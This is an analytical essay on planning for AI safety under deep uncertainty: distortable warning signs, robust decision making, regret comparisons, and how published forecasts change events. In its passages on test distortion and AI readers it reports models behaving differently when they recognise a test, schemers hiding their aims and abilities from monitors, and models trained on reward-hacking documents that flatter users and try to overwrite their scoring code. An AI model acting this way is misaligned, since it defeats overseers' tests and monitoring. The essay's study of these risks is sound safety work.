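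In practice, work on safeguards has sometimes started earlier. Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with prompting this work well before the company needed the safeguards. They say the early start was particularly useful for probes, which detect misuse from a model's internal activity. Installing probes meant changing many parts of Google's systems, which would have been hard to do quickly.

Some failures may come without warning. New anti-tank weapons came as a surprise in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, and Dewar and colleagues concluded from such cases that the army should immediately start hedging against the failure of its long-range weapons. A misaligned AI that could hide its aims would pose a similar problem. Google DeepMind tests for this by giving models realistic opportunities for sabotage. Shah and Farquhar doubt that these tests would catch a very competent schemer, though the tests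 may catch a less competent one first. A developer that relies on this is assuming that the less competent schemer will appear first, so it still needs monitoring and access limits in place beforehand.

### Warnings that someone can distort

Dewar and colleagues advise planners to prefer signposts that are hard to fake, because an enemy may try to deceive them. The people who watch a signpost may also have reasons to misread it. For example, an AI company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may have to delay a valuable product.

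When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company investigates. If it decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the threshold. This will often be right, since a cautious threshold will produce some false alarms. But managers who wanted to release the model could use the same rule to dismiss a real alarm, and the company concedes that its assessments often involve subjective judgement. The company may also use evidence from its own projects to measure how much a model helps with AI research. This evidence is probably better than a benchmark score, but outsiders cannot check it.

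Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page lists four versions of the company's safety rules between May 2024 and April 2026. Some of the changes made the rules stricter, such as the 2026 addition of "tracked" levels, which take effect at lower levels of ability, so frequent revision is not a sign of bad faith. But it makes it hard to tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test had changed.

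A model can also distort its own test results. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the exercise as a test of strategic skill. A misaligned model might instead behave well until the test was over. Google DeepMind tries to reduce the problem by building tests from situations in real use.

A company could make its signposts harder to distort by publishing each threshold before it tests the model and recording the date and reason whenever it moves one. It could also ask an outside evaluator to run some of the tests. Dewar and colleagues recommended something similar for the army. They thought intelligence or technology specialists would often be better placed to watch a signpost than the planners who had chosen it. An outside evaluator would need access to the company's strongest internal models and a way to raise the alarm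 without relying on the managers whose product was at stake.

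## Should AI safety plans be tested against many futures or built for one?

Assumption-based planning protects a plan only against failures that someone has imagined, and planners usually check those one at a time. Two other methods test plans against many futures at once. In robust decision making, planners run a plan through hundreds or even millions of simulated futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. In dynamic adaptive policy pathways, they plan a series of actions so that another is ready when the current one stops working.

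Nearcasters build a plan for one future, which may be right if that future is likely enough or if work on it does enough good. A simple example can show roughly how likely the future must be, or how much good the work must do.

### When nobody agrees on the odds

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. A government deciding whether to slow AI development has nothing like the records of millions of drivers that insurers use to price car insurance, and its advisers may also disagree about how AI would cause harm and how much economic growth to give up for safety.

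Convergence Analysis cites a tournament in which AI specialists and people with excellent forecasting records estimated the risk of extinction from AI. The two groups' estimates had not converged after months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to persuade each other.

Individuals are often very unsure too. In *Broad timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with a range of 3 to 100 years away.

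Ord and Kokotajlo give probabilities, so their uncertainty is not total. The uncertainty is still deep because informed people give very different probabilities, and the evidence does not show whose to use.

### How robust decision making works

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND thought that any small set of stories about the long-term future was "bound to be wrong". They proposed asking which actions would serve people's long-term interests across a very large set of futures. The method has five steps, which planners usually repeat several times:

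1. Sort the problem into the actions available, the uncertainties outside the planners' control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them.
2. Combine different values of the uncertainties into many futures, and simulate each candidate plan in every one.
3. Search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Compare the plans' regrets and costs.
5. Improve the plans, add any futures that seem to be missing, and run the test again.

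A plan is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, judged by the values of the different parties. It need not be the best plan in any of them. Robust plans often change in response to events. When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, they found no robust fixed strategy. They turned to an adaptive one called "Safety Valve", then searched for the futures in which it did worst.

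People are good at inventing plans, but they also tend to ignore evidence against those plans. A computer search can find failure cases that the plan's author would have preferred not to look for.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven American states. A 1922 agreement divided 15 million acre-feet a year among the states, and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The river may not carry that much in future.

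In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the main dams, began a study of the next 50 years. With RAND's help, they used robust decision making. They combined a large set of possible river flows with six scenarios of demand and two of reservoir operation, which made 23,508 futures. They used the Bureau's existing computer model of the river to simulate each of these futures month by month until 2060.

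One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The planners found that existing management was likely to fail if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record includes such conditions. Managers could use this finding without agreeing on a climate forecast, because they could compare the two figures with measurements of the river.

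The planners then tested sets of measures such as water conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each year, a simulated manager checked two reservoirs and the past five years' flow, and took the next measure on the list if conditions were bad enough. In futures with declining supply, the two sets that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A set with more environmentally focused measures cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

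In 2015 Evan Bloom extended the analysis by varying the triggers. Acting sooner prevented more failures but could cost more. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30 per cent or higher, the measures on the list would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

The states and the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation went on to develop some of the low-regret measures, and the Bureau kept using similar methods. When it had to replace operating rules that expire at the end of 2026, the Bureau explained that scientists had no agreed way to assign probabilities to future flows. It therefore compared its options by how often each kept reservoir levels above set thresholds across hundreds of simulations, according to ENR's *Reclamation Draft EIS Maps Post-2026 Operations for Colorado River Dams*.

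According to the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), a draft environmental study, even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that some experts thought the draft was still too optimistic, because its flow estimates did not allow for the scarcity that climate change could bring. Testing a plan against hundreds of futures is of limited help if the worst plausible ones are missing.

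In August 2026 the government set operating rules for the Colorado River for 2027 and 2028 only, within a ten-year framework for later decisions (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). This looks like an adaptive plan, and the Bureau had earlier proposed temporary rules so that it could learn from experience. But the seven states had also failed to reach a deal (Winslow, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*, 2026), and a government may prefer short-term rules when nobody agrees on long-term ones. It is therefore hard to judge how much the method influenced the final design.

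The plan cuts the allocations of Arizona, California and Nevada. Hager (2026), in *None for Utah, but big cuts for Arizona*, expects the Phoenix and Tucson areas to suffer most. The simulations could show when the reservoirs would run low, but not who should give up water. AI planners would face a similar limit. Two governments might agree on the conditions under which a joint slowdown would fail and still disagree about which should shut down more computing power.

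### Planning the next action before this one fails

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2012) recommends that planners commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. Planners first decide what counts as success, then work out the conditions under which present policy would no longer achieve it, called an adaptation tipping point. They do the same for each possible replacement and map the routes from one action to the next. Finally, they choose what to do now, which later options to keep open, and which signposts would trigger a switch.

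A hypothetical town has a dike that can cope with a one-metre rise in sea level. A barrier could cope with two metres but would take 15 years to build. If the sea rises by 2 centimetres a year, the dike will reach its limit in 50 years, so construction must start in year 35, when the sea will have risen 70 centimetres. If it rises by 1 centimetre a year, construction can wait until year 85, when the sea will have risen 85 centimetres. The town therefore has to monitor both the sea level and how fast it is rising.

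A new climate forecast would change these dates, but the dike would still fail at one metre. This appealed to the Dutch government, which had to update its plans when new national climate scenarios came out in 2006. The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and water supply, later adopted the approach.

An AI company could treat its safety measures in the same way. Suppose its method for monitoring models works up to a certain level on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, and a replacement would take six months to build. At 0.55 units of progress a year, work on the replacement must start when the best models are about 0.28 units below that level. If the rate of progress doubles, work must start at 0.55 units below. Planning this way is harder for a company than for a town that can measure the sea, because the company may not know at what level its monitoring stops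 working, especially if a model can hide its abilities.

The map also shows which actions close off others. If the town lets people build houses against the dike, it may have no room to widen it later. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord argues that research that makes AI reasoning unreadable in exchange for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done. One reason to agree is that once customers depended on the faster models, a company would have trouble going back to slower ones whose reasoning its staff could read.

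### Three plans and three futures

A planner can use regret to compare plans without a computer. In the invented example below, AI arrives early in a world like today's, early in a changed world, or late. The nearcast-based plan relies on what a leading company could do with today's institutions. The long-horizon plan focuses on new research fields and treaties, and the mixed plan does some of each. Higher scores are better, and regret is shown in brackets.

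| Plan | Early, world like today's | Early, changed world | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearcast-based | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | 1 (8) | 8 |
| Mixed | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 5 (4) | 4 |
| Long-horizon | 1 (9) | 3 (3) | 9 (0) | 9 |

One rule, known as minimax regret, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the mixed plan.

Another is to choose the plan with the highest expected value, which requires probabilities. The nearcast-based plan beats the mixed one by 3 points in the first future and loses by 4 in each of the others. If the first future has probability p, the nearcast-based plan has the higher expected value when 3p is greater than 4(1 − p), that is, when p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Planners who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 57 per cent.

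Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, as giving transformative AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving during the current American presidential term and a 35 per cent chance in the next, or 63 per cent by January 2033. That total is enough for the nearcast-based plan only if nearly all of the next term counts as "a world like today's". Ord expects that in 2028 the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as now. He suggests that by 2035 China might lead in chips, unemployment might be above 10 per cent, and different companies might be ahead. A nearcaster therefore needs to estimate how long the world will stay like today's as well as when transformative AI will arrive.

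Minimax regret avoids this problem by ignoring probabilities, but that can lead to poor choices. It would still pick the mixed plan if everyone were 95 per cent sure of the first future. Its choice can also depend on options that nobody wants. If a fourth plan that scores 0, 0 and 15 were added, the best score for a late arrival would rise to 15. The mixed plan's largest regret would become 10, while the long-horizon plan's would stay at 9, so the rule would switch to the long-horizon plan even though none of the original scores had changed.

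Ord considers it a common mistake to choose a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. Wiblin explains that this is mainly about the emotion of regret. People may avoid a project that takes years because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made it obsolete, even when the project was a good bet. The criticism also applies to the mathematical rule for minimising regret. A table of regrets is better for finding where a plan is weak than for making the final choice.

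### Should effort go where it matters most?

Karnofsky argued that work on the near future may do more good even if that future is unlikely. The table above treats a point as equally valuable in every future, so it leaves out this argument.

To include it, give the three futures probabilities of 20, 10 and 70 per cent, and multiply every score in the first future by a factor for how much more the work matters there. The expected values are then:

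| Plan | Factor of 1 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearcast-based | 2.9 | 10.9 | 20.9 |
| Mixed | 5.5 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Long-horizon | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

If work matters equally in every future, the long-horizon plan is best. If work matters ten times as much in the near future as in the later one, the nearcast-based plan is clearly best, and if it matters five times as much, the mixed plan is slightly ahead. When a planner can prepare for only one of the two futures, a 20 per cent chance of the near future and a factor of five are enough to favour preparing for it. If a mixed plan is also available, the factor must be above about 5.3.

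Minimax regret does not always favour caution. If the stakes in the first future are five times as high, the mixed plan's regret there rises from 3 to 15, while the nearcast-based plan's largest regret is still 8. The nearcast-based plan then has the smaller maximum regret and is the one to choose under this rule. Someone who finds probabilities too uncertain to use must therefore still decide how much is at stake in each future.

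The argument about leverage is therefore sound, but its conclusion depends on a factor whose size nobody knows. That factor will also shrink if many people follow the argument, because the near future will no longer be neglected. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may be planning too much around it. If so, a minister should probably move towards the nearcast-based plan and a safety funder towards the mixed one.

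Ord compares the choice to one facing a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. Ord recommends that individuals specialise according to their opportunities, while governments and the wider safety community make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeline.

### Work that can wait

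Some planners would leave many questions about the later future to AI, which may soon be able to do far more research than people can. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, then work done today has a 50 per cent chance of being almost worthless, and its expected value falls to about half. If the chance is 90 per cent, it falls to about a tenth.

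The chance that AI will take over a question is a good reason to give it less attention, but not always a reason to drop it. A researcher's best project may be worth more than twice the next best, in which case it would still come first after losing half its value. The split for a whole community can be worked out by assuming that doubling the number of people on a question halves what one more person adds. If three equally important questions have a 0, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being taken over by AI, then 160 researchers should split 100, 50 and 10.

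A researcher who takes on one of the less urgent questions should plan for the case in which AI help never comes, because the work matters little if it does. Help might not come if one company's AI advanced very quickly and the company used it for other things. Making timely AI help more likely may be even better, for example by building research tools for the people who will need them. Work that depends on building trust or installing equipment can't be left until the last moment, however clever the AI is.

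Ord also argues that a slow project can be worth doing even if transformative AI might arrive before it has an effect. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and in March Ord gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book would come too late if that happened, but allowing for this risk still leaves it with 80 per cent of its expected value. Even a project that lost half its expected value in this way could be the right choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one.

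### Objections to using many futures

Testing a plan against many futures takes time and money. The Colorado planners spent two and a half years consulting on the range of options in their *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026). If transformative AI is two years away, a similar process would finish too late. However, a planner can compare three plans in three futures in an afternoon, and Convergence Analysis thinks simple methods are probably more suitable for short timelines. But a comparison this small includes only the futures the planner thought of.

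The need for a model is a more serious problem. The Bureau of Reclamation had a tested simulation and long records of the river's flow. Nobody has anything comparable for how companies, governments and a misaligned AI would respond to one another. If a model wrongly assumes that rivals always obey the rules, every simulation will repeat the error. Lempert and colleagues propose varying the relationships in the model as well as the numbers, and requiring only that the futures be plausible. This helps when planners can name the competing theories, but it will not supply one that nobody has thought of.

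Critics can also object that robust plans are mediocre. The mixed plan does tolerably in every future but is best in only one. Whether that matters depends on whether safety comes in degrees or requires a minimum score. If a score of 5 is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the mixed plan always succeeds. If it takes an 8, the mixed plan always fails, but the nearcast-based plan succeeds in the first future. Specialisation partly answers this objection, because one group can prepare thoroughly for an early arrival while another prepares for a late one. But each group then has fewer people and less money, so both could still fall short.

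### Testing an AI policy

In 2024 Convergence Analysis proposed that AI researchers judge strategies across several scenarios and use the results to decide what to forecast. A researcher could start by combining three arrival dates with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. Combining them is useful because a late arrival might be better if safety is hard, and an early one if it is easy.

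The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as uncertainties are added. In a study of European competition law described by Convergence Analysis, Hua and Belfield had variables that could combine in 486 ways, so they considered most of them separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values between them, enough for 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce these to four scenarios. Four are much easier to work with, but they reflect what the experts already expected. Robust decision making instead uses a computer to search for the combinations that would make a particular plan fail.

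Scenario work from 2025 and 2026 offers more futures to test against. Forethought describes several orders in which AI could change society, and the AI Futures Project has written about an agreed delay and about a company only slightly ahead of its rivals. A planner could use these scenarios to test the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for new frontier models.

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, they would probably stay ahead despite the delay. If their lead is three months, they would probably lose it unless China waited too. The law might therefore work well in a world like today's but fail in one where export controls had helped China catch up. This test is rough because Chinese developers may learn from American models, so delaying those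 models could slow Chinese development too.

A government could still pass the law now and decide in advance when to reconsider it. If talks with China would take six months and the delay another four, officials should open the talks while the American lead is still well above ten months. If Amodei's estimate of the lead is right, they may need to start now.

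## What happens when the people a plan describes read it?

If the American government announced that it would open talks with China while its lead in AI was still above ten months, Chinese officials would read the announcement. They might hold out until the lead had shrunk, or decide that early talks suited them as well. Social scientists call this reflexivity, meaning the effect that a published forecast or plan has on the events it describes. The Dutch government can publish the sea level at which a dike will fail without making the sea rise any faster, but publishing a plan about governments, companies or AI systems can change how they act.

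### Prophecies that change the outcome

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the best-known kind of reflexivity in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it can't pay them. So many rush to withdraw their money that the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right from the start.

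In another of Merton's examples, two governments each believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's moves with "defensive" ones of its own, and both stockpile weapons until war does become likely. He also had some evidence from American trade unions, whose white members wanted to keep Black workers out because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Merton replied that many did so because the unions had shut them out of other jobs. In industries where unions had since admitted Black workers, he wrote, they had virtually stopped breaking strikes.

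Merton called a forecast that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy". *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road. Drivers then switch to that road and fill it.

By Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy has to be false at first. If two companies are already racing to build AI, someone who says so has not caused the race, though saying so may make it harder to stop.

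### Can a public forecast still be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not make accurate public forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. A forecaster could allow for their reaction, but people would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on. Two 1954 papers, *The Predictability of Social Events* by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one on elections by Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can sometimes come true even though people respond to it.

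Suppose two governments are deciding whether to race each other to superintelligence, and a respected forecaster announces a probability f that they will. The real probability then becomes a + bf, where a is the probability if the forecaster announces zero and b measures how strongly the governments respond to the forecast. If b is positive, expecting a race makes them more likely to start one, and if b is negative, the forecast worries them and makes an agreement more likely. The forecast is right when f = a + bf, which gives f = a/(1 − b). With a = 0.2, the correct forecast is 0.4 when b = 0.5, and about 0.13 when b = −0.5.

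| Announced probability of a race | Real probability if b = 0.5 | Real probability if b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

A forecaster who ignored the reaction and announced 0.2 would be wrong in both cases, but the repeated corrections that worried Morgenstern would lead to the right answer. When b = 0.5, the forecast goes from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and each correction halves the remaining error.

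The general result also holds when the line relating outcome to forecast is curved. On a square graph, the forecast runs along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1. A forecast is right when the two are equal, which is on the diagonal. If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, its graph is an unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right. Any such line has to touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast will come true.

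Governments often respond to thresholds, so the actual probability of an event can jump when the announced probability crosses one. Suppose governments hold emergency talks only if the announced probability of a race is at least 0.3, and the chance of a race is 0.1 with talks and 0.6 without them. No single forecast is then correct, because any number below 0.3 is too low and any number from 0.3 upwards is too high.

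*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who makes many predictions can avoid this problem by choosing among them at random. In the example, announcing 0.29 about two times in five and 0.3 the rest of the time would make the average forecast match the average outcome. Randomizing doesn't help someone who publishes one scenario about one race.

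An accurate forecast can still be bad, as Perdomo also shows. Suppose Merton's bank fails if experts say it will, survives if they say it will survive, and has an even chance if they say 50 per cent. All three forecasts are accurate, but one closes the bank and another tells depositors nothing useful. Similarly, in the table, when b is positive, the accurate forecast makes a race twice as likely as a forecast of zero would. When b is negative, the forecaster could prevent the race by announcing 0.4, but that forecast would turn out to be false. An author who wants to prevent a disaster therefore has a reason to exaggerate, but people who notice will trust the next warning less.

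The forecaster also has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes how far they will believe the forecast. If the governments give it half as much weight, b falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the correct forecast falls from 0.4 to about 0.27. So although the 1954 result shows that a correct forecast can exist, a real forecaster may never find it.

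Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. An AI company is a tracker if it speeds up because it expects its rivals to. Among trackers, whether a forecast comes true can depend mostly on whether people believe it.

Machine-learning researchers call the same effect performative prediction, a field that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded. If a video site's model predicts that people will like a video, the site displays it prominently and more people watch it. The company then retrains the model on viewing figures that its predictions have affected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the company can improve its predictions either by learning what people want or by steering them towards what it has predicted.

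### How Shell tried to steer governments

Shell's leaders had the same two options in the 1970s. Turnbull, who worked from British government archives and Pierre Wack's papers, argues that they wanted to "curate" the future more than to predict it. They feared that in an oil crisis, governments would take control of supplies and prices, and perhaps nationalise parts of the industry. To protect Shell's freedom to operate, its planners hoped to persuade governments to save energy instead, which would reduce demand for oil and weaken the exporters' bargaining position.

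Shell had unusually good access to the British government. Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director, ran the Central Policy Review Staff, a think tank inside Prime Minister Edward Heath's government. Several of the think tank's members had worked for Shell or were on loan from it. On 5 October 1971, Rothschild and Shell's David Barran told Heath to expect a major world energy crisis in 10 to 25 years.

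The warning had little effect at first, because the Treasury and the trade department expected oil prices to fall. In November Rothschild wrote a briefing that drew on Shell's arguments. Heath shelved it, fearing it would confuse ministers while the trade department was preparing an official study. The following spring he agreed to let Rothschild's staff write their own report.

The report, finished in May 1973, contained three scenarios, called EASY, SCARCE and CRISIS, in which oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75, $6 or $9. It recommended that the government stop closing coal mines, build power stations that could burn either coal or oil, and raise electricity prices to cover costs. Heath called a private meeting to discuss why the two studies disagreed. Rothschild told the ministers that they must enter "the world of futurology", where oil prices might quadruple. Prices did quadruple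 within about eight months.

The government still wasn't ready. Ian Read, a Shell employee on loan to Rothschild, was studying how Britain could save energy. A Treasury economist objected that higher electricity prices would add to inflation. An official at the environment department thought cutting the speed limit from 70 to 50 miles an hour would save little petrol. Read concluded in his first draft that saving energy offered "no solution to the immediate crisis". Shell's head of planning presented the company's advice in December 1973, during the embargo, and later recalled that the head of the civil service had slept through most of the talk.

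Turnbull sees a larger effect in later years. Read's study, published under the next government, started from the theory that prices alone should give people enough reason to save energy. Ministers kept price controls for the time being because they feared inflation. But in 1982 the Conservative energy secretary, Nigel Lawson, used a similar argument for bringing competition into the state energy industries, and in 1988 the government published its plan to privatise electricity.

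The evidence that Shell's scenarios reached ministers is strong, because Turnbull dates the meetings and names the people who carried the ideas from the company to the government. The evidence linking the scenarios to privatisation is weaker. Read and his colleagues also drew on American research, other officials took the case for free energy prices from the economist Harry Johnson, and some Conservatives had wanted to return state industries to private owners before Shell's warning. The scenarios probably gave ministers arguments and options, but Britain did not avoid the crisis.

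Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* puts these briefings in a wider context. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, published *The Limits to Growth*, a study warning that the world could not keep growing on limited resources. OPEC also called oil a limited resource and wanted its price to reflect future depletion. Both arguments threatened Shell. Andersson finds that Shell's scenarios repeatedly contrasted a prosperous world of free markets and multinational companies with a declining one run by governments. The planners also studied divisions within OPEC that the company might exploit.

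If Andersson is right, Shell used its scenarios to argue for a particular future as well as to test its own decisions. The scenarios could still contain good information, and Shell was right about oil prices when two government departments were wrong. But officials who receive scenarios from a company should ask which futures it left out. Shell left out one in which government control worked well.

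### Why armies keep their plans secret

Shell wanted governments to act on its scenarios, but armed forces usually hide their war plans because an enemy would use them. An enemy who knew that American troops had to arrive through one airfield could attack it first. Germany's 1914 plan similarly depended on seizing Liège before its defenders could prepare. Governments publish some military intentions, such as a promise to defend an ally, because a threat deters only people who know about it. They keep the details secret, though secrecy can also hide mistakes, as it did in the planning for Iraq.

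AI safety planners have to decide which parts of a plan to publish and which to keep secret. A rival government needs to know about a proposed agreement before it can join, but revealing how a company guards its models could help hackers.

### The reception of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. In their story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to do more and more of its AI research. China steals one of its models, and the race between the two countries intensifies. OpenBrain's later systems become better than any human researcher but only pretend to share their makers' aims. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a few people gain lasting control over superintelligence.

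The authors hoped the story would predict the next year or two accurately enough to help people prepare. But they also wanted people to prevent the endings it described, which would make its later predictions wrong.

More than a million people read the scenario within weeks. The most senior reader on record is the American vice-president, JD Vance. *se gyges response to ai 2027* quotes him telling the columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Kokotajlo says that researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have told him the scenario seems less wild to them than to the public. So some people in the laboratories have read it, though they may have expected fast progress anyway.

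*se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that many people treat AI 2027 as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and take it as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. Vance's interview fits this charge. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

*AI 2027* bases its case against racing on two claims, that China is close behind and that nobody knows how to control the AI the winner would build. A reader who accepts only the first claim has a reason to go faster. The story format makes this a danger, because a stolen model is easier to picture than an AI with hidden aims. However, the United States had been restricting exports of AI chips to China since 2022, so *AI 2027* did not create the rivalry by predicting it, though it may have strengthened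 it.

Vance's remark shows that he paid attention, but not that he changed his mind or his policy. Showing influence would require evidence such as a memo that cites the scenario, or an official who reversed a decision after reading it. More than a year after the interview, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (June 2026) found it unclear how his views on AI might translate into policy. Evidence may still emerge from government archives, which historians needed to trace Shell's influence.

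A correct prediction doesn't show that a scenario influenced events either. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. Companies were already building these agents when the scenario came out and had strong commercial reasons to continue, so the scenario probably didn't contribute to their rise.

### When the reader is an AI

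Developers train language models on text that includes stories in which AI deceives its makers. A model might learn from these stories that AI behaves this way, and then do the same.

Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in January 2025. They trained models on invented documents that claimed Claude, the company's AI, often games the scoring system used in training, but did not demonstrate how. The models became more likely to flatter users and occasionally tried to overwrite the code that scored them. The kind of further training that companies use before releasing a model removed the most severe behaviour.

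In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported a more direct test, in which they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Models trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made more misaligned choices in test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training reduced these effects but did not eliminate them.

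These experiments make the concern credible, but they are weak evidence about the effect of any one scenario. The models in the second experiment were much smaller than today's leading ones, and in both studies the researchers added many artificial documents on a single theme. *AI 2027* and all the articles about it would be a tiny part of a modern training set. The second experiment also suggests that developers can counter the problem by adding more text about well-behaved AI. That seems better than discouraging people from writing about a danger that others need to understand.

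Detailed descriptions of safety tests are riskier. If researchers publish the exact wording of a test, a later model may recognise it and behave well only during the test. Researchers can publish the results and the general method but share the wording only with other testers.

An author may also want an AI to read part of a plan. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, developers prepare to trade with any AI that begins to escape, instead of treating it purely as an enemy. The offer can influence an AI only if it knows about the offer and believes people will keep their word.

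### Publish, publish in part or brief privately

The project chose to publish *AI 2040* and gave Axios an early copy for its *First look* (2026). Publication lets anyone look for mistakes, and Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress soon criticised the proposal. It also lets a government in a crisis find an existing plan. Alexander describes *AI 2040* as a minimum standard, which voters can use to ask whether a politician has anything better.

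According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Publishing that estimate could discourage officials from trying. But officials who had never considered an agreement might see that one is possible and start work on it, which would raise the chance. The authors were right to publish the estimate, because if they had hidden their doubts and readers later found out, those readers would have less reason to trust the rest of the plan.

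A rival can also study a published plan for weaknesses. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and a government that wants to cheat could learn from this how much it might be able to hide. But the agreement is designed with cheating in mind, and the paper calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Unlike a war plan, which may fail if the enemy reads it, an agreement between governments that distrust each other has to work after both have read it.

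Publication could still cause trouble before the agreement begins. A company that expects limits on new data centres in 2030 has a reason to build as many as it can in 2029. Under the plan, if the agreement collapses, governments should destroy the data centres built after it began, but this would not discourage anyone from building earlier. Planners could reduce the incentive by basing each country's limit on the chips it had at a date that has already passed.

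Some authors publish only part of their thinking, or make part of it less prominent. *AI 2040* leaves the period after superintelligence arrives out of its main text and covers it in an epilogue and a supplement, which anyone can read. According to Astral Codex Ten, the worry was that details such as how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers. A busy official is more likely to finish the shorter version, but may support the plan without knowing where it is meant to lead. A summary that mentions the omitted subject in a sentence would reduce that risk.

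A private briefing allows more candour and keeps sensitive details from rivals, unless someone leaks them. But as Rothschild found, a prime minister can quietly shelve it. Nobody outside the room can correct its errors or point out what the person giving it stands to gain. If an AI company tells a minister that slowing down would let China win, the company may be right, but it also profits if the minister agrees. The minister could ask for a second briefing from someone with no financial stake, and keep a record of both for later publication.

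Most AI safety plans need the cooperation of several companies or governments, so their authors should usually publish everything except details that would help someone steal a model or defeat a safety test. They could first show a draft to officials who don't already share their views and ask what they would do after reading it. If many say they would speed up AI development, the authors should rewrite the draft before publishing it.
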